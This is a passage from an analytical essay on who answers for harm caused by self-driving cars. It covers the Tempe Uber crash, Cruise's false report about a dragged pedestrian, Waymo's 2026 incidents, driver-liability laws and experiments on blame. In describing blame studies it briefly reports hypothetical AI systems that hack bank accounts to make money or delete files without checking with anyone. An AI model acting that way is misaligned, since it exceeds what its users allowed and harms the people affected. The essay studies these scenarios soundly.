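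The Volvo had left the factory with its own emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians. This system switched off whenever ATG's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its system on. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British test centre, repeated the crash on a track with a dummy, and the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot.

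Training may explain why the software misclassified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. But people had decided that it should discard her past movements when her classification changed, wait a second before braking, and not brake hard if that would only make a collision less severe. ATG reversed all three decisions after the crash and found a way to keep Volvo's system on. In ATG's own simulation, the software it had by September 2018 recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. A test based on a past crash is easier to pass, so this result shows that a remedy was possible, but not that anyone had known beforehand exactly what to fix.

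### The operator and her employer

While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance began about six seconds before the impact and lasted five. According to the streaming service's records, her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react.

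The backup driver's lawyers gave a different account, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). They said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, while she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee. She wasn't watching the road in either account, but if her lawyers were right, she was looking at something her employer had given her for work.

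The NTSB attributed Vasquez's inattention partly to automation complacency, people's tendency to stop monitoring a machine properly when it seldom fails. She had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. Until the autumn of 2017, ATG had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record unusual events. It then gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the video. ATG had more than 1,000 staff and no safety division. Its head of operations was also its safety manager and had no experience in safety management.

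Almost any crash looks foreseeable afterwards, so the best evidence of whether ATG could have foreseen this one is what it knew beforehand. ATG trained its operators to handle pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and operators told the NTSB that they encountered them routinely. Between April 2017 and February 2018, ATG caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Nobody could have predicted that Herzberg would cross there that night while Vasquez was looking down, but ATG knew that pedestrians crossed outside crosswalks and that its operators sometimes looked away from the road. Its software depended on the operator when it misjudged a pedestrian.

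### Whom the agency named and whom the state prosecuted

The NTSB gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that ATG had contributed by assessing risk inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively and lacking measures against complacency. It blamed these failures on ATG's poor safety culture (the shared attitudes and habits that shape how an organisation treats risk). The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in an added statement.

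Vasquez comes first in that list, but the NTSB addressed none of its six recommendations to her. It addressed them to bodies that could make future tests safer: two to NHTSA, two to the state of Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle administrators and one to ATG.

In the criminal case, by contrast, Sheila Polk, the attorney for another Arizona county, found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The local prosecutor's office had passed her the charging decision because it had worked with Uber before. Her letter of March 2019 gave no reasons for her conclusion about the company (Polk, 2019). She returned the rest of the case and recommended that an expert determine what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, since the video of the collision probably didn't show events accurately. The NTSB did not adopt its findings about ATG's safety culture until eight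 months after her letter.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law-journal article. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) put her on supervised probation for three years. The prosecutor said at the hearing that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road, NHPR reported. Her lawyer replied that a crash was inevitable once Uber had put her in the car alone. He also said that the state, Uber, Vasquez and Herzberg all bore some responsibility, according to 12News.

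Both lawyers could be right. Vasquez had a clear task, knew the rule about phones and could have done what the job required, so she meets the usual conditions for blame. ATG's failures as her employer made her lapse more likely and more dangerous, but neither party's fault excuses the other.

*Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident* (Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli, 2023) sorts the NTSB's findings by role. It lists 17 findings, 11 of which the NTSB had treated as definitely contributing to the death. Of those 11, six concerned ATG, three concerned regulators and lawmakers, one concerned the operator and one the pedestrian. These counts don't measure how much each party contributed, since an analyst could easily split one finding into several. The paper identifies no specific legal duty behind any of ATG's six contributions, whereas Vasquez potentially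 had a legal duty to pay attention. This may partly explain why only she was prosecuted, though Polk's letter doesn't confirm it. Uber settled privately with Herzberg's family, so no civil court decided whether the company was liable.

The same researchers tested whether a standard safety diagram would have identified everyone involved. A bow-tie diagram puts a dangerous event in the middle, the threats that could cause it on the left, and the possible harms on the right. Between them are the barriers meant to prevent the event or limit the harm. Most of the barriers in Tempe belonged to ATG. The diagram left out the regulators and the pressure from directors to deliver a working product, and it had no barrier for the missing regulatory oversight. An engineer who checks only the existing barriers could miss one that somebody should have added. In the cyclist's case, a diagram of the developer's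 release process might show that one engineer approves updates without showing that there should be two.

### What Cruise's staff knew and what officials heard

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi ran over her and stopped. According to the Department of Justice, its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. She survived. Fortune (2024) reported that the software had wrongly labelled the crash as a side collision.

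Moving out of traffic makes sense after a minor side collision but is dangerous after running someone over. Cruise's engineers could have foreseen that the software would sometimes be wrong about what the car had hit, even if hardly anyone would have predicted this sequence of events. They could have made the car stay where it was until a person had checked. Cruise's internal investigation never established exactly what the remote staff who assisted its cars saw that evening.

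The organisation's failure was clearer after the crash. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how it had dealt with officials, and published the findings. According to Cruise, its leaders knew about the dragging by the next morning. More than 100 employees had heard of it before the company met NHTSA, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the mayor's office that day. Some of them briefed the officials. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had meant to disclose the dragging by playing the full video. In several meetings a poor internet connection interfered with the video, and Cruise's staff did not describe the dragging aloud.

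The DMV maintained that it had seen only part of the video and had learned of the dragging from another agency, according to the engineer Dan Luu's notes on the law firm's report. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. InsideEVs reported that the state's utilities commission alleged that Cruise had also withheld information about the dragging from it and had given it no video.

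Quinn Emanuel found no intentional deception, according to SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024). That finding is hard to reconcile with Cruise's later admission to the Department of Justice that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. Cruise had left the dragging out of a crash report to NHTSA. It accepted responsibility under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors agree to drop a charge if the company meets certain terms. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM. The firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but reported nothing about GM's. An investigation that a company pays for can cover the facts thoroughly but omit some of the people who might be answerable for what happened.

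Cruise admitted submitting a false report, but that didn't settle whether anyone was to blame for the dragging. It did establish that an organisation can be at fault for withholding an answer, even if the harm was partly bad luck.

### Waymo in 2026

On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. Several of the cars had driven into active construction zones, and one had tried to get past police who were holding back traffic. The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The restriction covers permits for both public service and driverless testing (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026) and will last until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*). Waymo says the incidents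 caused no collisions or injuries. It stopped freeway rides in all five US areas where it had offered them (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

The DMV acted against the permit holder, which it could do without first finding out which part of the software had failed or which engineer had approved it. The technical cause is presumably some weakness in recognising or responding to closed lanes, but the public accounts do not identify it. The human decisions are easier to see. Potter notes that Waymo had already halted freeway rides in California once that year because of safety problems on highways. Before resuming them, Waymo had to decide that the cars were ready, and it should be able to show what evidence it relied on.

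In a case much closer to the cyclist's, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The child had run out from behind a double-parked vehicle and had minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting the child. Using its own model, the company estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had driven cautiously enough near a school at drop-off time.

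Waymo's comparison starts when the child appears, but NHTSA's question also covers how the car was driving before then. A car can react faster than any human and still have been going too fast for a street full of children. If a careful driver would have slowed to 10 miles per hour on seeing double-parked cars outside a school, the car should be compared with that driver. A developer can decide and test in advance how much its car should slow down near a school, even though nobody can predict which child will run out.

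### Why safety investigators avoid blame

Under the NTSB's rules, its investigations are "fact-finding proceedings with no formal issues and no adverse parties". The NTSB aims to prevent further accidents and does not determine anyone's rights or liabilities. Nobody may use its reports as evidence in a civil suit for damages. People who expect an investigator to punish them have a reason to hide mistakes, and an investigator looking for a culprit may stop after finding one. Ryan Conmy and colleagues connect this with a just culture, in which an organisation encourages staff to report incidents without fear of blame so that others can learn from them.

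In Tempe this approach produced quick results. Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department took part in the investigation, and ATG handed over the car's data and ran simulations. The NTSB told ATG about problems as it found them. When ATG resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had two people in each car again, a system that alerted supervisors when an operator looked away, and a separate safety department. The criminal case, which took more than five years, did not change any of these measures.

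However, the NTSB's rules did not guarantee frank answers. Vasquez told its investigators that she had put her personal phone in her bag and had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The data contradicted her claim about the tablet, and the streaming records cast doubt on her claim about the phone. The police were investigating her at the same time, and the NTSB's promise not to blame witnesses did not bind prosecutors.

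Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the same separation. It provides for statutory inspectors to investigate incidents involving vehicles that the government has authorised to drive themselves. Their purpose is to identify, understand and reduce the risks of such vehicles, not to establish blame or liability. They can enter premises, examine evidence and require people to give information. The Act separately makes it an offence for a company responsible for a self-driving vehicle to withhold safety information or give false safety information, with a more serious offence where death or serious injury is involved.

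This combination suits a case like Cruise's. A company may fear losing its permit if it gives a full account, so a promise not to blame anyone may not be enough to make it speak. The threat of prosecution for concealment gives it a reason to disclose, without treating every honest mistake as a crime. If the taxi had hit the cyclist in Britain, an inspector could have required the developer to produce its test records even if she never sued.

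The main drawback of keeping investigations separate from blame is that somebody else has to deal with blame, and may do it badly. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB found serious failures at Uber's self-driving unit, but the prosecutor declined to charge the company and the family's settlement ended the civil claim, so nobody at Uber had to justify in court the decision to leave operators alone in the cars. Vasquez, the operator, did have to answer for looking away. Herzberg's family could read the investigators' detailed explanation of the crash, but that doesn't replace a justification from the people who made the decisions. Keeping learning separate from blame therefore works well only if a court, a regulator or the company itself also makes those people answer for their decisions.

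### Was any of this beyond everyone's control?

The findings differ in strength, since the NTSB published a full report on Tempe while the Waymo matters are recent.

| Case | Causes in the machine | Decisions by people | Failures of the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | It kept misclassifying Herzberg and mispredicted her path | Engineers delayed braking, managers removed the second operator, and Vasquez looked away | ATG rarely checked its operators and had no safety division |
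| Cruise, 2023 | It mistook the crash for a side collision and did not detect the woman underneath | Designers let the car move again without a human check | Cruise omitted the dragging from a report to NHTSA |
| Waymo on freeways, 2026 | It entered closed construction zones | Waymo resumed freeway rides after an earlier halt | Not yet established |
| Waymo in Santa Monica, 2026 | It could not stop in time once the child appeared | Its developer determined how the car adjusts its speed near schools | Not yet established |

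None of these cases clearly fits Matthias's description of a harm that a learning machine puts beyond everyone's control. Tempe fits it worst, because ATG expected its unfinished software to make mistakes, put an operator in the car for that reason, and then weakened that safeguard. The software's changing labels are still the kind of behaviour Matthias had in mind, and nobody could have predicted their sequence.

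The Cruise crash is a better candidate, because the woman ended up under the taxi through an unlikely chain of events that began with another driver. But the dragging depended on a rule about when a car may move after a collision, and people can write and change such a rule. In Santa Monica, nobody may have been at fault, if the child ran into the road with too little warning for any reasonably cautious driver. Such accidents also happen to human drivers, so machine learning would not be needed to explain this one.

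Matthias could object that investigators look for things to change and will nearly always find some. That is a good reason not to treat every recommendation as proof that somebody was careless. He could add that these cars do not rewrite their own software on the road, so their crashes don't test his argument about machines that do. There are also too few crashes to show that a responsibility gap never occurs.

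The case against ATG is strong because evidence from before the crash shows it knew of the dangers. In the cyclist's case, the developer's test records could matter just as much.

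## Whom the law and the public hold answerable

A court may have to decide who pays for the cyclist's broken arm before philosophers agree on whether the taxi is an agent. Lawmakers have mostly avoided that question by deciding separately who or what counts as the driver and which person or company answers for the driving. As Porter and colleagues point out, no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons. So even where the law calls the software a driver, nobody can sue or fine it.

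### How American states define the driver

Under a 2019 Florida law, an automated driving system that is switched on "shall be deemed to be the operator of an autonomous vehicle", whether or not anyone is inside. Traffic law mostly places duties on drivers, so legislators had to say how it applies to a car without one. An injured cyclist would still have to claim against the owner, the taxi firm or the manufacturer.

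Tennessee's 2017 law uses a similar label to protect owners. When a court decides whether an owner is liable for a crash, it treats the system as the driver if the owner used it reasonably and followed the manufacturer's instructions. In the same year, Texas legislators instead made the owner of the driving system the operator, "solely for the purpose of assessing compliance" with traffic laws, but treated the system itself as licensed to drive.

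In Georgia, an operator can be anyone who "causes a fully autonomous vehicle to move or travel". In the cyclist's case that is probably the taxi firm, but on a literal reading it could be the passenger who pressed the start button. North Carolina avoids this difficulty for moving violations by holding the registered owner responsible.

None of these laws depends on a finding about what the software can do. If a driverless taxi crossed from Florida into Georgia, its software would stop being the legal operator at the state line, even though it drove the same way.

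In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty Waymo after an illegal U-turn but let it go without a ticket because there was no driver to give one to. Since 1 July 2026, a 2024 state law has allowed officers to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. Unlike an ordinary traffic fine, the notice matters mainly because it alerts the DMV, which issues the company's permits and can restrict or suspend them.

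### Britain's authorised self-driving entity

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is the most explicit in separating the car that drives from the company responsible for it. Before a car may legally drive itself, the government must authorise it, and a company must take general responsibility for ensuring that it continues to drive safely and legally. This company, called the authorised self-driving entity, must be of good repute and have the money and competence to do the job.

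Some authorised cars will still need a person who can take over, known as the user-in-charge. While the car is driving itself, that person is not guilty of an offence for how it drives. This immunity ends if the car asks the user to take over and the time allowed runs out. It doesn't cover duties that have little to do with steering, such as insuring the car. A driverless taxi has no user-in-charge, so a licensed operator must oversee its journeys.

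Under the Act, a vehicle "commits a traffic infraction" if it does something that would have been an offence had a human driver done it. But the penalties fall on the responsible company, which the regulator can fine or order to correct the problem or put right its effects. Floridi could accept this wording as easily as the starred actions in the York diagrams.

If the cyclist had been hit in Britain, the developer would probably be the authorised entity and the taxi firm the licensed operator. Neither could avoid regulatory action by blaming the passenger. The cyclist would normally claim compensation from the taxi's insurer, which could then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

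### Keepers and manufacturers in Germany and the EU

In Germany, the keeper of a vehicle, meaning roughly whoever runs it for their own purposes and bears its costs, must compensate people it injures, even if the keeper did nothing wrong. The main exception is force majeure, such as an extraordinary natural event. The taxi firm would therefore owe the cyclist compensation, though less if she was partly at fault. German law doubles the usual limit on compensation for death and injury to €10 million when an automated system was driving.

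At Level 3, the person who switches the system on remains the legal driver even while the car steers. At Level 4 there is no driver, but a human "technical supervisor" must be able to switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres. The keeper must insure the supervisor's liability as well as its own, which can protect an employee from financial ruin after a mistake.

Germany created these Level 4 rules in 2021. Kizilirmak (2026) explains in *Robotaxis in Deutschland* that a commercial service needs separate approvals for the vehicle, the area where it drives, its registration and the carriage of passengers. Most German projects are still tests or pilots. In September 2026 Waymo announced test drives in Munich and a public service towards the end of 2027.

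The cyclist could also claim against the manufacturer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes clear that software is a product and that its developer can be liable for a defect without having been careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that one is likely. A developer can't defend itself by showing that the car was sound when it left the factory if the developer's own later update caused the defect, as may have happened here. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that no American jurisdiction has enacted a comparable strict-liability rule for AI products.

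| Place | The driver of an empty taxi | Who answers for its driving | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | The driving system | Owner, operator or manufacturer, under ordinary liability law | In force since 2019 |
| Texas | The driving system's owner, for traffic law only | The same owner, for traffic violations | Passed in 2017 |
| California | Whoever causes the system to engage | The manufacturer receives notices of violations | Notices possible since 1 July 2026 |
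| Britain | Nobody | The authorised entity and licensed operator, with the insurer paying victims | Passed in 2024, with the full scheme planned for late 2027 |
| Germany | Nobody, but a person supervises | The keeper, and the manufacturer for defects | In force since 2021 |
| EU product liability | Not defined | The manufacturer, including a software developer | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

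### Judging a computer driver like a human one

In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), the lawyer William Widen and Philip Koopman propose that American legislatures create a legal category of "computer driver" so that courts can judge the driving. A court could then find the computer driver negligent and make its manufacturer pay for the harm. In a claim for a defective product, an injured cyclist might instead need experts to show what was wrong with the software's design.

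In *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen propose holding an automated vehicle to the care that people expect of an attentive and unimpaired human driver in similar circumstances. The jury would ask whether such a driver would have hung back when the cyclist approached the parked van. If so, the developer would be liable, and nobody would have to explain the neural network. The developer could still argue that the cyclist was partly to blame for pulling out without looking. The proposal also includes rules for judging fault when a car hands control back to a human.

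This resembles the legal fiction that Burton and colleagues proposed, but they would have made the system's user pay. The manufacturer is a better choice for the taxi, because it can change how every car in the fleet passes cyclists. Widen and Koopman also want to keep the current US arrangement, in which the federal government regulates equipment and the states regulate drivers.

A good overall safety record would not excuse negligent driving on a particular trip. A fleet that hits fewer cyclists than human drivers do could still owe compensation to a cyclist it hits through negligent driving. Koopman and Widen elsewhere list several criteria that an acceptably safe vehicle must meet, including avoiding negligent driving, causing less harm overall, and not shifting risk onto vulnerable people.

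A verdict against the computer driver would not show that anybody at the developer had been careless, any more than a false claim in a safety case does. The proposal is a good way to decide who pays for bad driving, but someone else would have to examine the decision to release the software.

### When the car and the driver both fail

Jurors would bring their own ideas about blame to such a case. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad et al. (2020) asked people about blame in hypothetical crashes where a car killed a pedestrian. Each shared-control car had a main driver and a second driver who was supposed to correct the main driver's mistakes. Either could be a human or a machine.

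In the first experiment, 786 American participants rated each driver's blame and causal contribution from 0 to 100. In one story, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. Participants rated whichever driver had made the mistake about 64 points higher than the other, and whether that driver was a machine made little difference.

When both drivers failed to avoid the pedestrian, however, participants rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine. A machine that was the main driver averaged 68 points if its partner was another machine but 57 if its partner was a human, although it had done the same thing in both cases. The same change of partner lowered a machine's average from 68 to 53 when it was the second driver.

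*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, a 2018 preprint by Awad, Levine and colleagues, found that humans did not, on average, receive less blame when somebody else could also have prevented the death. They received between 73 and 78 points whether they shared the car with a human or a machine. Participants reduced the machine's blame without clearly adding to the human's, so some of the blame went to neither.

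The size of the effect varied between experiments. When 375 participants read stories that looked like newspaper articles, the human's rating was 10.7 points higher than the machine's. In the last experiment, with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the difference was only 2.6 points. This sample, the best of the five, suggests that the bias is real but often small. People still blamed the human more in 33 of the 40 demographic groups that Awad et al. examined.

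Awad et al. worry that juries will be too lenient with manufacturers when a human driver also made a mistake, giving manufacturers too little reason to improve their cars. They compare this with the period before the 1960s, when people blamed crashes on drivers and manufacturers had little reason to design cars that protected occupants. They therefore suggest that national safety rules may work better than standards set by juries. The comparison supports having safety rules, but a difference of 2.6 points is weak evidence that juries would excuse manufacturers. Real jurors also hear evidence and instructions that these participants did not.

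In the second experiment, which had 779 participants, some read about a fully automated car whose occupant had no part in the driving. The preprint's figures show that they still gave the occupant around 30 points. This result is less prominent but may be more important for a driverless taxi. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (Zhai et al., 2026) cites similar research in which people held occupants responsible partly because they expected them to foresee possible harm.

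### Whether people see a guilty mind

Himma and Véliz think a machine without feelings can't be a moral agent, but many people seem willing to attribute knowledge to one. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave each of 513 Americans one of twelve versions of a story about Jarvis, who spreads a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot that made its own decisions. Jarvis either knew about the pollution or didn't, and either rain diluted the fertiliser or many people fell ill. Participants answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

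When the story said that Jarvis knew about the pollution, participants agreed about equally that the employee, the company and the robot knew. Stuart and Kneer suspected that people might say a robot "knew" only loosely, so they also offered the more cautious statement that Jarvis "had information". Participants did not favour it for the robot any more than for the human. People may still have different ideas of what knowing involves, which a rating scale wouldn't reveal.

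Jarvis's knowledge affected blame far more than the type of agent he was. Knowledge accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame that the other factors left unexplained, and agent type for about 4%. But when people fell ill, participants blamed the robot significantly less than the employee or the company.

Readers also seemed to blame the robot less when it caused harm than when rain prevented the harm, which is the opposite of how people usually judge humans. Stuart and Kneer favor the explanation that a real injury makes people look for a responsible human, but their experiment can't confirm this because they didn't ask about one. The evidence for the reversal is also weak. Each version had only about 43 readers, and the difference was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution and not significant when it didn't.

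Other experiments have found that people judge machines more harshly. In *Humans, machines, and double standards?* (2023), participants given dilemmas in which a crash was unavoidable tended to judge a human driver's choice more permissible than the same choice by an autonomous vehicle, possibly because people can imagine having to decide in a split second but find it harder to put themselves in a car's place. So people don't seem to favour humans or machines as a general rule. Their judgments depend on who made a mistake, who else was involved and whether they are rating blame or permissibility.

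### Whether calling a machine an agent protects its makers

Timaite and Castelle feared that companies could shift blame onto a system by calling it "agentic". The evidence that a machine's independence shields its users from blame is stronger than the evidence that it shields its makers. In *Intelligence brings responsibility* (2023), participants judged a driver who had an AI assistant. After a crash, they rated the driver about half a standard deviation less responsible if the assistant had been switched on than if it had been off. They rated the assistant nearly one standard deviation more responsible if it had been on.

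In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied how much an AI decided for itself. About 160 British and American participants read about an AI that hacked into bank accounts, then rated the user's and the AI's blame from 0 to 100. When the user had told the AI to hack the accounts, the user's blame averaged 87 and the AI's 47. When the user had only asked it to make money and the AI chose the method, the user's blame averaged 50 and the AI's 74. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made almost no further difference.

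These participants had a good reason to blame the user less, since asking for money is innocent and ordering a theft isn't. The result therefore doesn't show that the word "agent" misled anyone. A later experiment came closer to testing the effect of a description. Participants read about the same AI described as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. Blame for the innocent user fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. The figure of 50 came from participants whom Carro and Lagnado had recruited for an earlier study and who were several years younger on average, so the description may not explain the whole difference.

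Another of their experiments, with a final sample of 159 participants, added the developer. The developer's blame did not differ significantly between the obedient AI and the one that chose its own method. This is limited evidence that autonomy doesn't protect makers, because the developer's conduct also differed. It had discovered the danger of the obedient AI and released it anyway, but had failed to run the tests on the other. Mentioning the developer lowered the ratings of the user but hardly affected those of the AI. People seem to have divided responsibility among the humans and judged the machine separately.

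According to Zhai et al., Li and colleagues found in an experiment that people held manufacturers and the government more responsible when an autonomous vehicle caused a crash than when a human driver did. By contrast, Carro and Lagnado report a 2024 study by Joo in which seeing a mind in an AI led people to blame the AI more and hold the human involved less accountable. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes an experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people gave a robot more blame or credit when it acted autonomously, even if its autonomy made no difference to the task.

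None of these experiments tested whether the label protects the taxi's developer. A test would have to keep the crash and the developer's conduct the same, call the software an "agent" in one version and a "product" in the other, and ask participants how much they blamed the developer. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to suspect that the word could mislead people, but not to treat it as an established way for companies to escape blame.

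### Where a machine's blame goes

American jurors are not allowed to assign fault to a machine, even if they blame it. Nguyen and colleagues gave 199 Americans stories in which generative AI contributed to an accidental harm, such as the loss of a company's data. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. Of the 190 people in the main analysis, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story.

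Nguyen and colleagues then told participants that the AI wasn't a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. Suppose a participant had first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. If the company took over all of the AI's share, it would now have 55%. In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim or the user rather than to the company.

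That figure partly reflects rescaling. If people keep the same proportions among the remaining three, the victim's share in this example rises from 10% to about 12% and the user's from 35% to about 41%. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed for this, the victim or user still received extra blame in 27% of the answers. Participants may also have changed their answers just because they were asked twice. No comparison group answered twice without learning the legal rule, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the change the rule caused.

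A shift in fault can still have serious consequences for a victim. If the cyclist's injury is worth $100,000 and jurors move five percentage points of fault from the taxi to her, she loses $5,000 where courts simply deduct the victim's share. Under the older rule of contributory negligence, which some American jurisdictions keep, a victim who is even slightly at fault gets nothing.

People who thought of everyday AI systems as having minds were hardly more likely to blame the AI in the stories. The correlations were 0.12 for seeing such systems as able to plan and control themselves and 0.11 for seeing them as able to feel, and either could be due to chance. Some participants blamed the AI because it had deleted files without checking with anyone. Others gave it a share of the blame but added that it could do only what the company allowed. Blaming a machine is therefore a poor sign that someone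 considers it a moral agent, and in a survey it may be a way of criticising the company behind it.

### Crumple zones and sinks

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology's reputation.

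One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the reactor had too much cooling water, but it was losing water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and managers had ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters. Early news reports still focused on human error. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected. American coverage emphasised the pilots' confusion, although the French investigators had also criticised their training and the information the aircraft gave them.

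Elish chose these cases to illustrate the idea, so they show that it can happen but not how often. She also describes a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation overdoses, in which newspapers blamed the computer and not the technicians. The technicians couldn't see that the machine had malfunctioned, and by the time the story became public, months of inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. People seem more likely to blame an operator when news of an accident spreads quickly and the operator appears to have had a chance to prevent it.

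The experiments by Awad et al. support only part of this account, since participants were lenient toward the machine but did not shift its share of the blame to the driver. In Tempe, the state convicted only the operator, which fits Elish's pattern better. But she had looked away from the road, and an operator in a moral crumple zone can still deserve some of the blame. In that case, the unfairness is that other people's decisions receive so little attention.

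Elish was writing about public perceptions. The legal counterpart of her crumple zone is the "liability sink", and the York team feared that the doctor using its diabetes program could become one. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, warn that doctors who use AI may have to answer in law for errors over which they have little control. If a doctor makes the final decision on an AI's advice, a patient's lawyer has an obvious person to sue. The paper argues about how the law could work in hospitals and doesn't establish how many doctors have been held liable for a machine's mistake.

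Britain's immunity for the user-in-charge directly addresses the same problem in cars. The immunity would be less useful if a car could hand over control just before a crash and leave the user responsible, so the time allowed for taking over matters a great deal. Germany's insurance for technical supervisors protects them from the cost of a claim, but not from public blame.

The taxi in the cyclist's case has no driver to take the blame. It might fall instead on the safety engineer, whose name is on the approval, or on the cyclist. Elish notes that, according to the public record, human drivers were at fault in most crashes involving Google's early driverless cars, but that many of these were rear-end collisions. She suggests that the cars may have driven so cautiously that people behind them misjudged what they would do. A company could similarly say that the cyclist pulled out unexpectedly,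 without mentioning that careful drivers expect cyclists to do this.

### Public blame and deserved blame

All these experiments measure how people assign blame, which may differ from how they should. A larger survey with the same results would not show that people assign blame correctly. For example, some people would blame the passenger in a driverless taxi, who has neither the control nor the knowledge usually required for blame.

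Public reactions still matter to lawmakers, because a jury might share them. They can also show that people are applying a standard inconsistently. If participants blame a machine less when its partner is human, but don't reduce a human's blame in the same way, they need a reason for the difference. They might say that a machine only does what people built it to do. That would be a good reason to hold the manufacturer answerable, but a poor reason to reduce the total blame.

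It may be right to blame a distracted driver more than the software, because a driver who has agreed to watch the road can break a promise and the software can't. But it may be wrong to conclude that the driver deserves more blame than the company that designed a job hardly anyone could do attentively for hours.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest a legal remedy for misplaced blame. If a company deployed or used generative AI without reasonable care, a victim could recover from that company all the compensation due, even if jurors had put most of the fault on another defendant. A similar rule for driverless cars would help the cyclist if jurors blamed a taxi firm that couldn't pay, but it wouldn't help her recover compensation for any share of the fault that they had wrongly assigned to her.

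## What calling the system an agent adds to a safety case

Companies write safety cases, and investigators write reports, without deciding whether a driverless car is an agent. To see whether they are missing anything, we can list what the word might add and check whether each item would change a claim, a piece of evidence, someone's duty or a remedy. This comparison is original, but its parts come from philosophers and engineers. The result depends partly on what "agent" means. Floridi and Sanders require only that an agent be interactive, autonomous and adaptable. List's agents pursue goals, and his moral agents can also judge right and wrong.

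### A threshold with a moral name

Floridi and Sanders's threshold function has the same form as a safety case's acceptance criterion. They call a system evil if it violates the threshold, while an engineer would say it failed its criterion.

Setting a limit on risk does not require calling the system evil, since regulators already set limits without doing so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on approving fully automated vehicles, defines "unreasonable risk" as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Because this definition combines the risk to passengers with the risk to everyone else, a taxi fleet could stay within the limit while injuring more cyclists than human drivers do. A cyclist could fairly object to this criterion, but calling the taxi evil would not strengthen her objection.

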